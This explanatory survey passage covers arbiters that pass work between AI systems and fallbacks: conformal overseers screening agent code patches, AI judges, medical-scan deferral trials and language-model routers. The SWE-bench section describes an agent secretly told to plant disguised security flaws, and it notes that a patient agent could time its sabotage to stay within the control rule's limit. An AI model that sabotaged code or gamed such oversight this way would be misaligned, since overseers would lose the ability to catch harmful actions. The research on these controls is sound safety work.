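2. Each overseer *i* gives a score *qᵢ* to every proposed action *a* and to the baseline *a*₀.
3. The arbiter adds up the differences to get a penalty, Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|.
4. It chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), and ties go to the baseline.

Here λ is the weight on the overseers' concerns. Suppose the agent rates a patch (a proposed change to the code) at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.3, and each of ten overseers scores the patch 0.2 below the baseline. These differences add up to a penalty of 2, so the arbiter chooses the baseline once λ reaches 0.3. If each overseer scores the patch only 0.05 below the baseline, the penalty is 0.5 and λ must reach 1.2. The penalty uses absolute differences, so an overseer that rates the patch above the baseline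 also increases the penalty.

After each action, the arbiter receives the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe action, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where η is a step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions offset the increase from one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in twenty.

Above some level λ̄ the arbiter always picks the harmless baseline, so λ can't climb more than one step beyond it. The rise in λ also records how far the total loss has run ahead of the limit. Together these facts give, for *T* actions and a starting weight λ₀,

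average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and the target is 5%, the guaranteed limit is 8.7% over 300 actions and 5.04% over 30,000. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the cases. But the guarantee requires a harmless baseline, the true loss after every action, and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from the baseline. If they all gave a harmful action exactly the baseline's scores, its penalty would be zero, so no value of λ could block it.

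### How much the overseers contributed

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task. The first came from 9 to 12 rounds of work, the second from 5 to 8, and the third, which served as the baseline, from 1 to 4. On about half the tasks, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the first patch, disguised as an ordinary coding choice. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

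For comparison, the last column of the table shows the share of tasks, calculated from their results, that a system would solve if it ignored the overseers. This system would take the first patch on a random fraction of tasks and the baseline on the rest, with the fraction set to give the same rate of flawed patches.

| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by random mixing |
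|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the first patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates follow the targets closely, but using the overseers raises the share of tasks solved by at most 1.2 percentage points over random mixing, or about four tasks in 300. The rates can follow the targets even when the overseers are poor, because λ rises after every violation. A rate close to the target is therefore evidence that the feedback rule works, while evidence of the overseers' judgement has to come from the number of tasks solved. The rule did not always hit the target, however. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5% target, a single overseer gave a violation rate of 7.1%, compared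 with 4.7% for ten. The results also omit an obvious baseline, always taking the second patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

An earlier version of the experiment shows the needless withholdings more clearly. The agent planted flaws on about 30% of tasks, and with a 5% target the arbiter blocked 78.7% of those flaws. It did this by falling back on the baseline for 66.5% of all tasks, so more than a third of tasks went to the baseline even though they had no planted flaw.

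The overseers did somewhat better on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In the game *Pendragon Rising*, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 30.0% and earned a reward of 435. With a 10% target, the violation rate fell to 8.2% and the reward to 332. Random mixing at the same violation rate would have earned about 301.

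### Agreement with people on the cases a judge accepts

A 5% limit on wrong handovers is measured as a share of all cases, so if the arbiter hands over only a tenth of them, half of those handovers can be wrong without breaking the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the limit also holds only on average, over both the possible held-out sets and new cases. An unusually easy held-out set produces a threshold that is too permissive. With 999 held-out cases and fine-grained scores, the true rate can exceed 5% for nearly half of all possible sets and 6.2% for about one in twenty.

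Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a stronger guarantee on both points. They studied language models that judge which of two answers most people would prefer. A cheap judge goes first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case passes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. When the system does give a verdict, it is guaranteed to agree with the human majority at least 1 − α of the time. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out set.

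The developer sets a threshold by starting with the strictest value and lowering it while an upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement stays below α. For a single judge that accepted 999 held-out cases, a 5% limit with 90% confidence allows 40 disagreements, compared with 49 under the average guarantee. The developer sets each later judge's threshold using the cases that earlier judges passed on. Every judge meets the limit on the cases it accepts, so the whole chain does too, and the developer only has to divide δ among the judges. Other guarantees for chains of models don't show how much error each stage contributes, according to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026).

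In a test on summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement. The chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. When the researchers chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate with no safety margin, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

The method works well only if confidence ranks the cases correctly, so that stricter thresholds bring fewer disagreements. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) shows that this ranking can fail on new data and trains the confidence score to make such failures rarer. *SCOPE* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit the error rate among accepted judgments.

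### A dangerous kind of case can fail every time

A limit on the average error rate counts all wrong handovers equally. Suppose 20 of the 999 held-out cases are destructive deletions, and the arbiter wrongly approves all 20. It also makes 29 wrong handovers among the other 979 cases. With 49 wrong handovers in total, it still passes at α = 0.05. In a million similar actions, it would approve about 20,000 destructive deletions.

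The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the tool calls of language-model agents, with separate error limits for fields such as the recipient, account and credentials. The average error over the whole call could stay within the limit while the error in one field exceeded its own.

Rare groups need a lot of data. With 20 deletions, the condition becomes (total loss + 1)/21 ≤ 0.05, which allows no wrong handovers. With fewer than 19 deletions, the condition can't hold at any threshold, so the arbiter must withhold every deletion. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled deletions. If deletions make up 2% of the traffic, the developer must collect about 50,000 cases to find that many.

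The developer must also name the groups in advance, and the arbiter must be able to identify each case's group. For example, a gate that reads only the command `make clean` can't detect that a particular Makefile puts it in the group of destructive deletions. Even within a single group, averages can be misleading. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examines judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It recommends reporting how many documents have at least one such contradiction, because an average rate below 5% can hide documents on which the judge is unreliable.

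### The labels must be right

The limit applies only to errors that the labels record. If the labellers, whether people or programs, miss half of the wrong handovers, the 49 recorded are half of 98 actual ones, and a 5% limit permits a true rate of nearly 10%. More held-out cases would not help, because the labellers would miss half of the wrong handovers in those cases too.

On MACHIAVELLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and separate calls to the same model labelled which actions were violations. Those labels also determined the baseline action, so the baseline's 0.0% violation rate is guaranteed by construction. If the labels miss a kind of deception, the arbiter gets no information about it. Overman and Bayati prove that random labelling errors average out over time but a consistent bias doesn't. The SWE-bench labels were much better because the experimenters had planted the flaws.

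Jung and colleagues define the correct label as whatever most people prefer. One of their examples therefore counts as a success even though the AI judge and all the annotators preferred a detailed answer that calls the inventor Nikola Tesla "she" over one that simply calls him a great electrical engineer. *CS-WCP* (2026), which calibrates AI judges, warns that a conformal guarantee does not establish that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

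### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails when the mix of cases changes. If deletions rise from 2% of actions to 10% and the arbiter's error rate on each kind of action stays the same, its overall rate of wrong handovers rises from 4.9% to 12.7%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that guarantees on language-model outputs fail under such shifts unless someone verifies them again.

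If only the mix of cases has changed, weighting can restore the limit. The developer counts each held-out deletion five times and each other case about 0.92 times, so that the held-out set resembles the new traffic, and then chooses a stricter threshold. The estimate becomes noisier, as if it came from about 750 cases instead of 999. Weighting requires the developer to know the new proportions, and *CS-WCP* addresses situations where they are uncertain. Weighting also assumes that cases of each kind are as difficult as before, and it can't help with a kind of case that is missing from the held-out set.

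A milder shift may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The chain still met its target in more than 90% of splits. At a target of 85% agreement, though, it judged 55.4% of cases, down from 63.2%. The questions still came from the same source, so this is weak evidence about larger changes.

Recalibrating with fresh labels requires fewer assumptions about the shift. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* recalibrates under the new conditions to restore the guarantee. Where it keeps the old thresholds, it reports only measured error rates. Overman and Bayati's online method recalibrates after every action. They tested it by raising the share of tasks with a planted flaw from 20% to 80% for a hundred tasks, then lowering it again. With a 5% target, the rates of flawed patches in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1%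 and 3.8%. A majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold reached 18.2% in the middle phase.

This adaptation depends on learning the true loss after each action, and a patient agent could exploit it. If λ starts at 0, where the overseers' scores have no effect, one violation raises it to 0.285 and nineteen safe actions bring it back to 0. An agent that timed its sabotage could deploy one flawed patch in every twenty without exceeding the 5% limit. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The arbiter becomes stricter only after a loss, so it could not respond to an agent deleting a production database until after the deletion.

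## Medical screening: which scans a person must read

A limit on an arbiter's errors is only as reliable as the labels it is based on, and in medical screening those labels eventually become available. A biopsy shows whether a woman whom doctors called back has cancer, and a tumour that everyone missed often causes symptoms later. Researchers can therefore compare an arbiter's decisions with the patients' outcomes.

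In medical screening, the AI is a classifier that looks for signs of disease in a scan. It is trusted less than the clinician, who is the fallback, so deferral means the AI passes a scan to the clinician. Deferring needlessly takes up a clinician's time, while wrongly leaving the decision to the AI can mean a patient's disease goes undiagnosed.

### Learning from past readings

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, described CoDoC, an arbiter that Google built as an add-on to existing diagnostic AI. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, established by biopsy or other follow-up. It never receives the scan. From a few hundred such cases, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each level of the score. Typically, the AI decides cases with very low or very high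 scores, and the clinician decides the rest.

On a large set of old British mammograms (breast X-rays), CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing any more cancers. In simulations it also cut the number of cases that clinicians had to read by two thirds. But the test used readings that clinicians had recorded before CoDoC existed, so it can't show how radiologists would read if they knew that an AI had kept the easy scans and sent them only the doubtful ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that hospitals and manufacturers would have to study this before using such a system on patients.

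### Two learned arbiters and five measures of doubt

CoDoC is added to a finished classifier, whereas the methods with consistency proofs usually train the deferral decision into the network. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested two of these methods on glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. They had 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They used a tenth of the photographs for testing, so the test set had roughly 300 diseased eyes.

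The first learned arbiter was a single network trained with a loss from Mao, Mohri and Zhong that is both Bayes-consistent and realizable *H*-consistent. The second, trained with the 2020 surrogate loss, had two stages. A group of classifiers ran first, and a small network then used their outputs to choose a label or defer.

Wundram and Baumgartner compared these with five ways of measuring a classifier's uncertainty. Here nobody trains the deferral decision. The developer sets a threshold, and any image with more uncertainty than that goes to the doctor. The simplest measure uses the classifier's score *s* for glaucoma and calculates 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0.1 at a score of 0.95. The other four produce ten answers for each image and measure how much they vary:

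- An ensemble uses ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network ten times with random parts switched off.
- SWAG draws ten sets of network weights from a distribution fitted to the path that training took.
- A Bayesian neural network learns such a distribution directly.

They expected the uncertainty measures to work better on unfamiliar images, because a learned arbiter learns from one particular training set when to defer.

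The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the AI's accuracy on healthy eyes and on diseased ones, calculated over the images it kept. A classifier that called every eye healthy would have an ordinary accuracy of 97% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. If an arbiter defers the right images, balanced accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. Without deferral, the two learned systems recognised only 64% and 44% of the diseased eyes, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

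As the deferral rate rose, both learned arbiters helped at first and then got worse, one from about 15% and the other from about 40%. The two-stage arbiter had learned a shortcut of mostly deferring diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier would have labelled them correctly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 eyes have glaucoma and the classifier would recognise 15 of them. If the arbiter defers those 15 and five of the other diseased eyes, the doctor sees 20 diseased eyes, but the classifier keeps the remaining ten and labels them all healthy. A clinic may well want a doctor to look at every likely case of glaucoma, so the harm is to the ten patients whose photographs no doctor sees.

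The learned arbiters were also hard to control. To change how often one defers, the developer changes the cost of deferral in the loss and retrains the network. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each, and slight changes in the cost produced large jumps in the deferral rate. They then added five levels of blur and five levels of random noise to the test images. On these images, lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made the one-stage arbiter defer less. If a hospital with a deteriorating camera lowered the cost to have doctors read more of its images, they could end up reading fewer.

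On the noisy images, the two-stage arbiter did worse at every deferral rate because it deferred images the classifier got right and kept images the classifier got wrong. None of this contradicts the consistency theorems, which don't cover a shift like the added noise.

The uncertainty measures did better overall, though not uniformly. On ordinary images, accuracy rose with deferral for the simple score, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. On noisy images, it rose only for SWAG and the Bayesian network, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that a hospital would have to set its threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place. All five tended to be overconfident, and a small change in the threshold could result in every image being deferred.

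This is evidence against two arbiters on one dataset. Wundram and Baumgartner believe that the two are representative of learned deferral but say that they need to test more. The losses, as they used them, also contained no clinician's answers, so the arbiters could learn when the classifier was likely to fail but not when a doctor would do better. Uncertainty measures, by design, can't show when a doctor would do better either.

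Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data. All seven classifiers failed, with an AUC between 0.41 and 0.61. AUC is the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. The two-stage system recognised none of the diseased eyes. Wundram and Baumgartner considered it meaningless to study deferral on top of classifiers this poor, so they did not. Yet this is when a clinic most needs an arbiter, which should send every photograph to a doctor, and nobody knows whether any of the seven would have done so.

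### When the clinician changes

The fallback expert can change over time, as can the images. Mou and colleagues built two versions of a time-aware arbiter and tested them on chest X-rays as well as small photographs, where they did better than a standard arbiter at sorting the pictures. One version has a separate deferral output for each time slot in the working day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from case to case and receives as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

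The X-rays came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital. It has no record of how individual radiologists performed over time, so Mou and colleagues simulated one. They took the pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by doctors in training, which compared each draft with the version a senior doctor had reviewed. The two versions generally grew less alike over the day, except for a recovery around midday that was weaker towards the end of the week.

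With this simulated radiologist, the average AUC of the combined system rose from 0.792 with a standard arbiter to 0.837 with an arbiter that had one output per time slot, and the recurrent version did about as well. In a second simulation, based on an emergency department, the average AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.807. The time-aware arbiters assigned more scans to the AI as the radiologist tired, while the standard one sent scans to the radiologist at an almost constant rate.

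However, Mou and colleagues had to exaggerate the fatigue pattern. When they first scaled it to the balanced accuracy of three real radiologists, which ranged from 0.695 to 0.885 across five diagnoses, the changes in accuracy were too small to alter the best deferral decision. They then amplified the changes until accuracy varied between 0.5 and 1. They call the result a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

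Time should change the arbiter's decision only if the clinician's accuracy crosses the AI's. If the AI is right on 70% of some kind of scan, and the clinician declines from 90% to 80% over the day, the arbiter should defer to the clinician all day. The experiment shows that an arbiter can follow large swings in accuracy, but there is little evidence that ordinary fatigue produces them. In the records behind the earlier photograph experiment, only 18 of 2,571 people lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

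If a time-aware arbiter wrongly infers that the clinician is tired, it gives more cases to the AI and reduces human oversight. Mou and colleagues recommend that clinicians remain able to override the arbiter, and say it must be tested with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

### A triage rule in a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, which involved about 106,000 women, used an AI score in live screening rather than testing it on stored data. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, the score determined whether one radiologist was enough or the scan fell back to the usual double reading. This is a milder form of handover, because a radiologist still read every scan.

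Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the rule:

1. The program, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
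3. Examinations in roughly the top 1% of risk carried an extra flag. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
4. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. This happened 342 times.

The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. They still decided whether to recall each woman, and they recalled only 38.9% of those with the extra flag.

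A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

The table combines the counts from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), published in *The Lancet*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises the final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years.

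| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 44.2%. Screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the number of false alarms hardly changed.

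### Why the missed cancers matter most

The number of cancers found at screening isn't enough to establish that dropping the second reader was safe. Doctors take biopsies only from women they recall, so if a lone radiologist clears a scan that contains a tumour, the screening records won't show the mistake. The tumour may later be diagnosed as an interval cancer, meaning one found between screenings. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes the frequency of interval cancers as a central measure of how well a screening test works.

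A British study shows how much an AI's measured detection rate can depend on follow-up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The AI caught 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found. When the researchers added the cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, the figure fell to 54.1%, although the scans and the AI's answers were the same. By that second count, the radiologists who had read the scans first caught 43.7%.

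In the Swedish trial, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the drop from 93 to 82 could easily be chance. The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (*p* = 0.031).

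The comparison group is essential because an outcome shows what was wrong with the patient but not what the other decider would have done. When a woman develops an interval cancer after a single reading, a second radiologist might have missed it too, or there may have been nothing to see at the time, so nobody can tell which individual cases were wrongly handed over. Random assignment avoids this problem by showing how many cancers double reading misses among similar women.

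The trial tested a whole procedure, however, and the triage rule was only one part of it. Removing the second radiologist from more than nine tenths of examinations should, if anything, cause more cancers to be missed. The scores and marks shown to the radiologists probably more than made up for that loss. If the marks were good, a procedure with a worse triage rule might therefore still have found more cancers than the control group. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks. A hospital can decide whether to adopt the procedure without that comparison, but the results don't measure how good the arbiter is.

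Two years of follow-up is also too short to show how much the extra detection helped. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The types of tumour were reassuring, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and the lowest grade of pre-invasive disease did not increase. Hernström and colleagues say longer follow-up is needed to establish the benefit.

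### New software, scanners and populations

Because tumours don't adapt to the arbiter, a miss rate measured in a trial should hold for as long as the women, the scanners, the software and the radiologists' habits stay much the same. But software soon changes. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the final results, on interval cancers, came out in January 2026. Version 2.1 of Transpara, which succeeded the version tested in the trial, had been available to clinics since December 2024.

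Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran the old and new versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Of the 737 screen-detected cancers, the old version gave 87.1% a score of 10 and the new one gave 93.5%. The new version raised 58 cancers to a score of 10 but lowered 11 from it. Under the Swedish rule, those 11 women would have lost their second reader. Both of the original radiologists had found three of the 11 cancers at least moderately suspicious, so a single reader would probably have caught those. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down.

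Checking an update against an archive like this is much faster than running a new trial. Before installing the update, a hospital could run it on old scans with known outcomes and look at the cases that would no longer get a second reader. The hospital would still not know how radiologists respond to the new scores. Larsen and colleagues note that the effect on recalls and false alarms is also unknown.

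The same version of an AI product can give different results in different places. Transpara 1.7 gave 10.1% of the Norwegian examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% of those in the Swedish trial. The two programmes used scanners from different manufacturers and invited women of different ages, and either difference could have contributed to the gap. Hernström and colleagues list among the trial's limits that it used one make of scanner and one AI product, in a Swedish programme that recalls few women. The trial did not record ethnicity.

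Kelly and colleagues found that their AI recalled 10.9% of women on a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. The AI acts as an independent reader that recalls a woman or clears her, so its threshold serves a different purpose from the Swedish one, but it can fail in the same way.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect care. They used a threshold they had set on data from about 2016. At the two services that ran these sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first radiologists recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked the scans about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so the threshold was the main problem. After about two weeks, they made it stricter, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

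Two weeks is far too short to learn which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate to make that correction. The recall rate can show that an AI recalls too many women, but not that it recalls the wrong ones. More direct measures need far more data. The 9,266 examinations in London included only 73 cancers found at screening, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 such cancers for each group of women, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

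According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening. A region that reads all its scans this way no longer has a comparison group. It could keep a random 5% of women on double reading, but if it screened 100,000 women, only about nine of the 5,000 in that group would have interval cancers in two years. A moderate rise in interval cancers among the other 95,000 would be very hard to tell from chance, and by the time enough cases had built up, the software would probably have changed again.

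## Routers that choose which language model answers

Language-model routers are among the easiest arbiters to check. Their developers can usually put the same question to every model, compare the answers with an answer key, and find out which model the router should have chosen. By contrast, when only one radiologist has read a scan, nobody knows what a second would have seen. Some routers turn out to send nearly every question to the same model.

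In a router, the strong model is the capable model and a cheaper one is the fallback. Since the main worry is usually price, the error that hurts users most is needless withholding, where the router sends a hard question to a model too weak to answer it.

### How a router learns

A router chooses one model before any model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher contrast this with a cascade, in which a larger model takes over if a smaller one's answer looks poor, as in Jung and colleagues' chain of AI judges. A router avoids generating an answer that is then discarded, but it must choose based on the query alone.

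Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, define the task formally. A typical router works as follows.

1. The developer runs every model on every past query and records a reward *r* between 0 and 1 (1 for a correct answer) and a cost *c* in dollars.
2. A text encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
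3. For a new query, the router estimates each model's reward and cost from these records. One simple method, *k*-nearest neighbours, averages the records of the 100 or so most similar past queries.
4. The router picks the model with the highest estimate of *r* − λ*c*, where λ is the amount of reward that the designer would give up to save a dollar.

Suppose the router predicts that the small model will be right 80% of the time at $0.001 an answer, and the large model 90% of the time at $0.02. With λ = 2, the estimates (accuracy minus λ times price) are 0.798 and 0.86, so the large model answers. With λ = 10, they are 0.79 and 0.70, so the small model answers.

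Where there is no answer key, developers base the rewards on people's preferences or an AI judge. RouteLLM, one of the routers in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and did better once its developers added comparisons by an AI judge. A company's own logs are cheaper, but they contain only the answer of the model that was in use at the time. As with the missing second radiologist, the developer then has to estimate how the other models would have done.

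### A router that always gave the same answer

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models of different sizes on 51,689 queries. An AI judge graded every answer 0, 1 or 2. They defined the right choice for each query as the smallest model that earned a 2. They then trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection and tested them on 3,000 others.

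The routers made the right choice for 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the test instructions. Always choosing the smallest model would have worked just as well, since it was the right choice for 79.3% of them. The routers had learned to do almost exactly that. Two of them never correctly chose a larger model. The third, a small language model that read the full text, correctly chose the second-largest model for 3.6% of the instructions that needed it, and never correctly chose either of the other two larger models.

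The router was 79.27% accurate on 3,000 instructions, making 622 mistakes. In 621 of them, it sent a hard query to the smallest model instead of a more capable one, and in the other it chose a larger model than necessary.

Garg and Sagtani confirmed the diagnosis with two controls. This router received simple features of the query, such as its length and punctuation. In one control, they replaced those features with random numbers. In the other, they kept the features but shuffled the correct choices among the training queries. Accuracy was 79.30% in both, and neither version could have learned anything about which queries were hard.

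This failure, majority-class collapse, follows from the training objective. If four in five queries suit the smallest model, a clue must be at least four times as common among the remaining fifth as among the rest before choosing a larger model improves accuracy. Length and punctuation are much weaker clues, so a router trained for accuracy learns to pick the smallest model every time.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the router's accuracy fell to 39.2% because the smallest model could handle a smaller share of the questions. The router had not learned to match questions to models, and it kept choosing the smallest model as before. That model earned full marks on 38.1% of the medical questions, and no model did on 3.0%, so always choosing it is right for about 39% of the questions that any of the models could answer.

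The harm to users was still real. The smallest model got 42.9% of the medical questions right by the answer key, and the largest got 83.3%. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needs. The router chose the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

A developer can counter the collapse by giving more weight in training to the rarer choices. With this change, accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router recognised between 9% and 55% of the queries that suited each model. Garg and Sagtani take this as proof that the task is learnable. The evidence is weak, because the router recognised an average of 31% across the four models, and guessing would give 25%.

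The training labels may also have been wrong. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the largest model picked the right letter 82.1% of the time, but the AI judge gave it full marks only 58.3% of the time. A length limit had cut off 65% of the answers to these questions, and the judge tended to mark incomplete answers down. A router trained on such grades would send too many MMLU questions to the smallest model. On the medical questions the judge was too generous, giving the largest model full marks on 88.8%, apparently because wrong answers were written in fluent medical prose. The three routers learned only from Alpaca, which has no answer key, so nobody knows how many of their labels were wrong. The judge was itself one of the four competing models, so its grades needed checking too.

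### Whether a safety router beats one good model

Comparing a router with a constant choice exposed the collapse, but the comparison is fair only if the designer could have made that choice in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied this in *False Floors* for safety routers, which send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. The natural baseline is to send every request to the safest single model in the pool.

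Researchers can pick that fixed model by its performance on the training data, as a company could before launch, or by its performance on the test data, which no company can do. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, uses the test results to pick its fixed model but doesn't give its routers access to them.

Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public set of results for 44 models on 393 requests for harmful content in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. To imitate distribution shift, they split the categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They ran this test on 200 random pools of two, three and five models, and on the full set of 44.

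The router's score for model *i* on request *x* was

*w* · *pᵢ*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) · *p̄ᵢ*

where *pᵢ*(*x*) is the predicted chance of a harmful answer, *p̄ᵢ* is the average of those predictions for that model, and *w* is a weight chosen on the training data. The model with the lowest score answers. If *w* is 1, the router judges every request separately. If *w* is 0, the request drops out of the formula and one model answers everything.

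| Models in the pool | Harmful answers, fixed model chosen with the test results | Harmful answers, fixed model chosen on training data | Router compared with the first | Router compared with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.73% | 22.99% | +3.55 points | −0.71 points |
| 3 | 12.78% | 19.51% | +5.36 points | −1.38 points |
| 5 | 6.54% | 16.22% | +7.32 points | −2.36 points |
| 44 | 0.00% | 11.27% | +8.19 points | −3.08 points |

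The router allowed more harm than the model chosen with hindsight at every pool size, and it did not beat that model in any pool. The same router allowed slightly less harm on average than the model chosen on training data.

Part of the advantage of picking the best model in hindsight is luck. Suppose ten models each answer harmfully 10% of the time, independently of one another. On a test of 20 requests, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them gives no harmful answers, and such a model would be the one picked in hindsight. In the full pool of 44 models, every test group had at least one model with a perfect record, so no router could have beaten the hindsight pick.

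But most of the advantage came from the shift in categories between training and testing. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in training, hindsight added only 0.3 to 3 percentage points. A model that is safest on four groups of categories may be far from safest on the fifth, and only someone with the test results knows which model to switch to.

Choosing one model by its average predicted harm, rather than judging individual requests well, accounted for 98.2% of the router's small gain over the honest baseline in pools of two models and all of it in larger pools. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, the router used the same model as the baseline for every test request, so the median difference was exactly zero. In the remaining comparisons, it almost always used one different model for every request.

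Lowering *w* during training made sense because the router's predictions of harm had an AUC of only 0.65 on unfamiliar categories. In simulations, a router with *w* = 1 needed an AUC of about 0.79 to match the honest baseline in a pool of two, and 0.68 in the full pool. On the random split, where the AUC was 0.86, the router did choose different models for different requests, and it beat even the model chosen with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing on safety can therefore work as long as requests resemble those in training, but the hardest cases for a safety device are the ones nobody has seen.

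The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In pools of two, shift gives hindsight an extra advantage of 4.1 points, but this falls to 1.1 without the copyright category, which supplied 100 of the 393 requests. With only one of the two judges, the 11.27-point gap in the full pool shrinks to 1.2. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven safety datasets under rules fixed in advance, and three met the original criterion. On LLMRouterBench's own data, with its full pool of 20 models, choosing the fixed model with hindsight made no difference.

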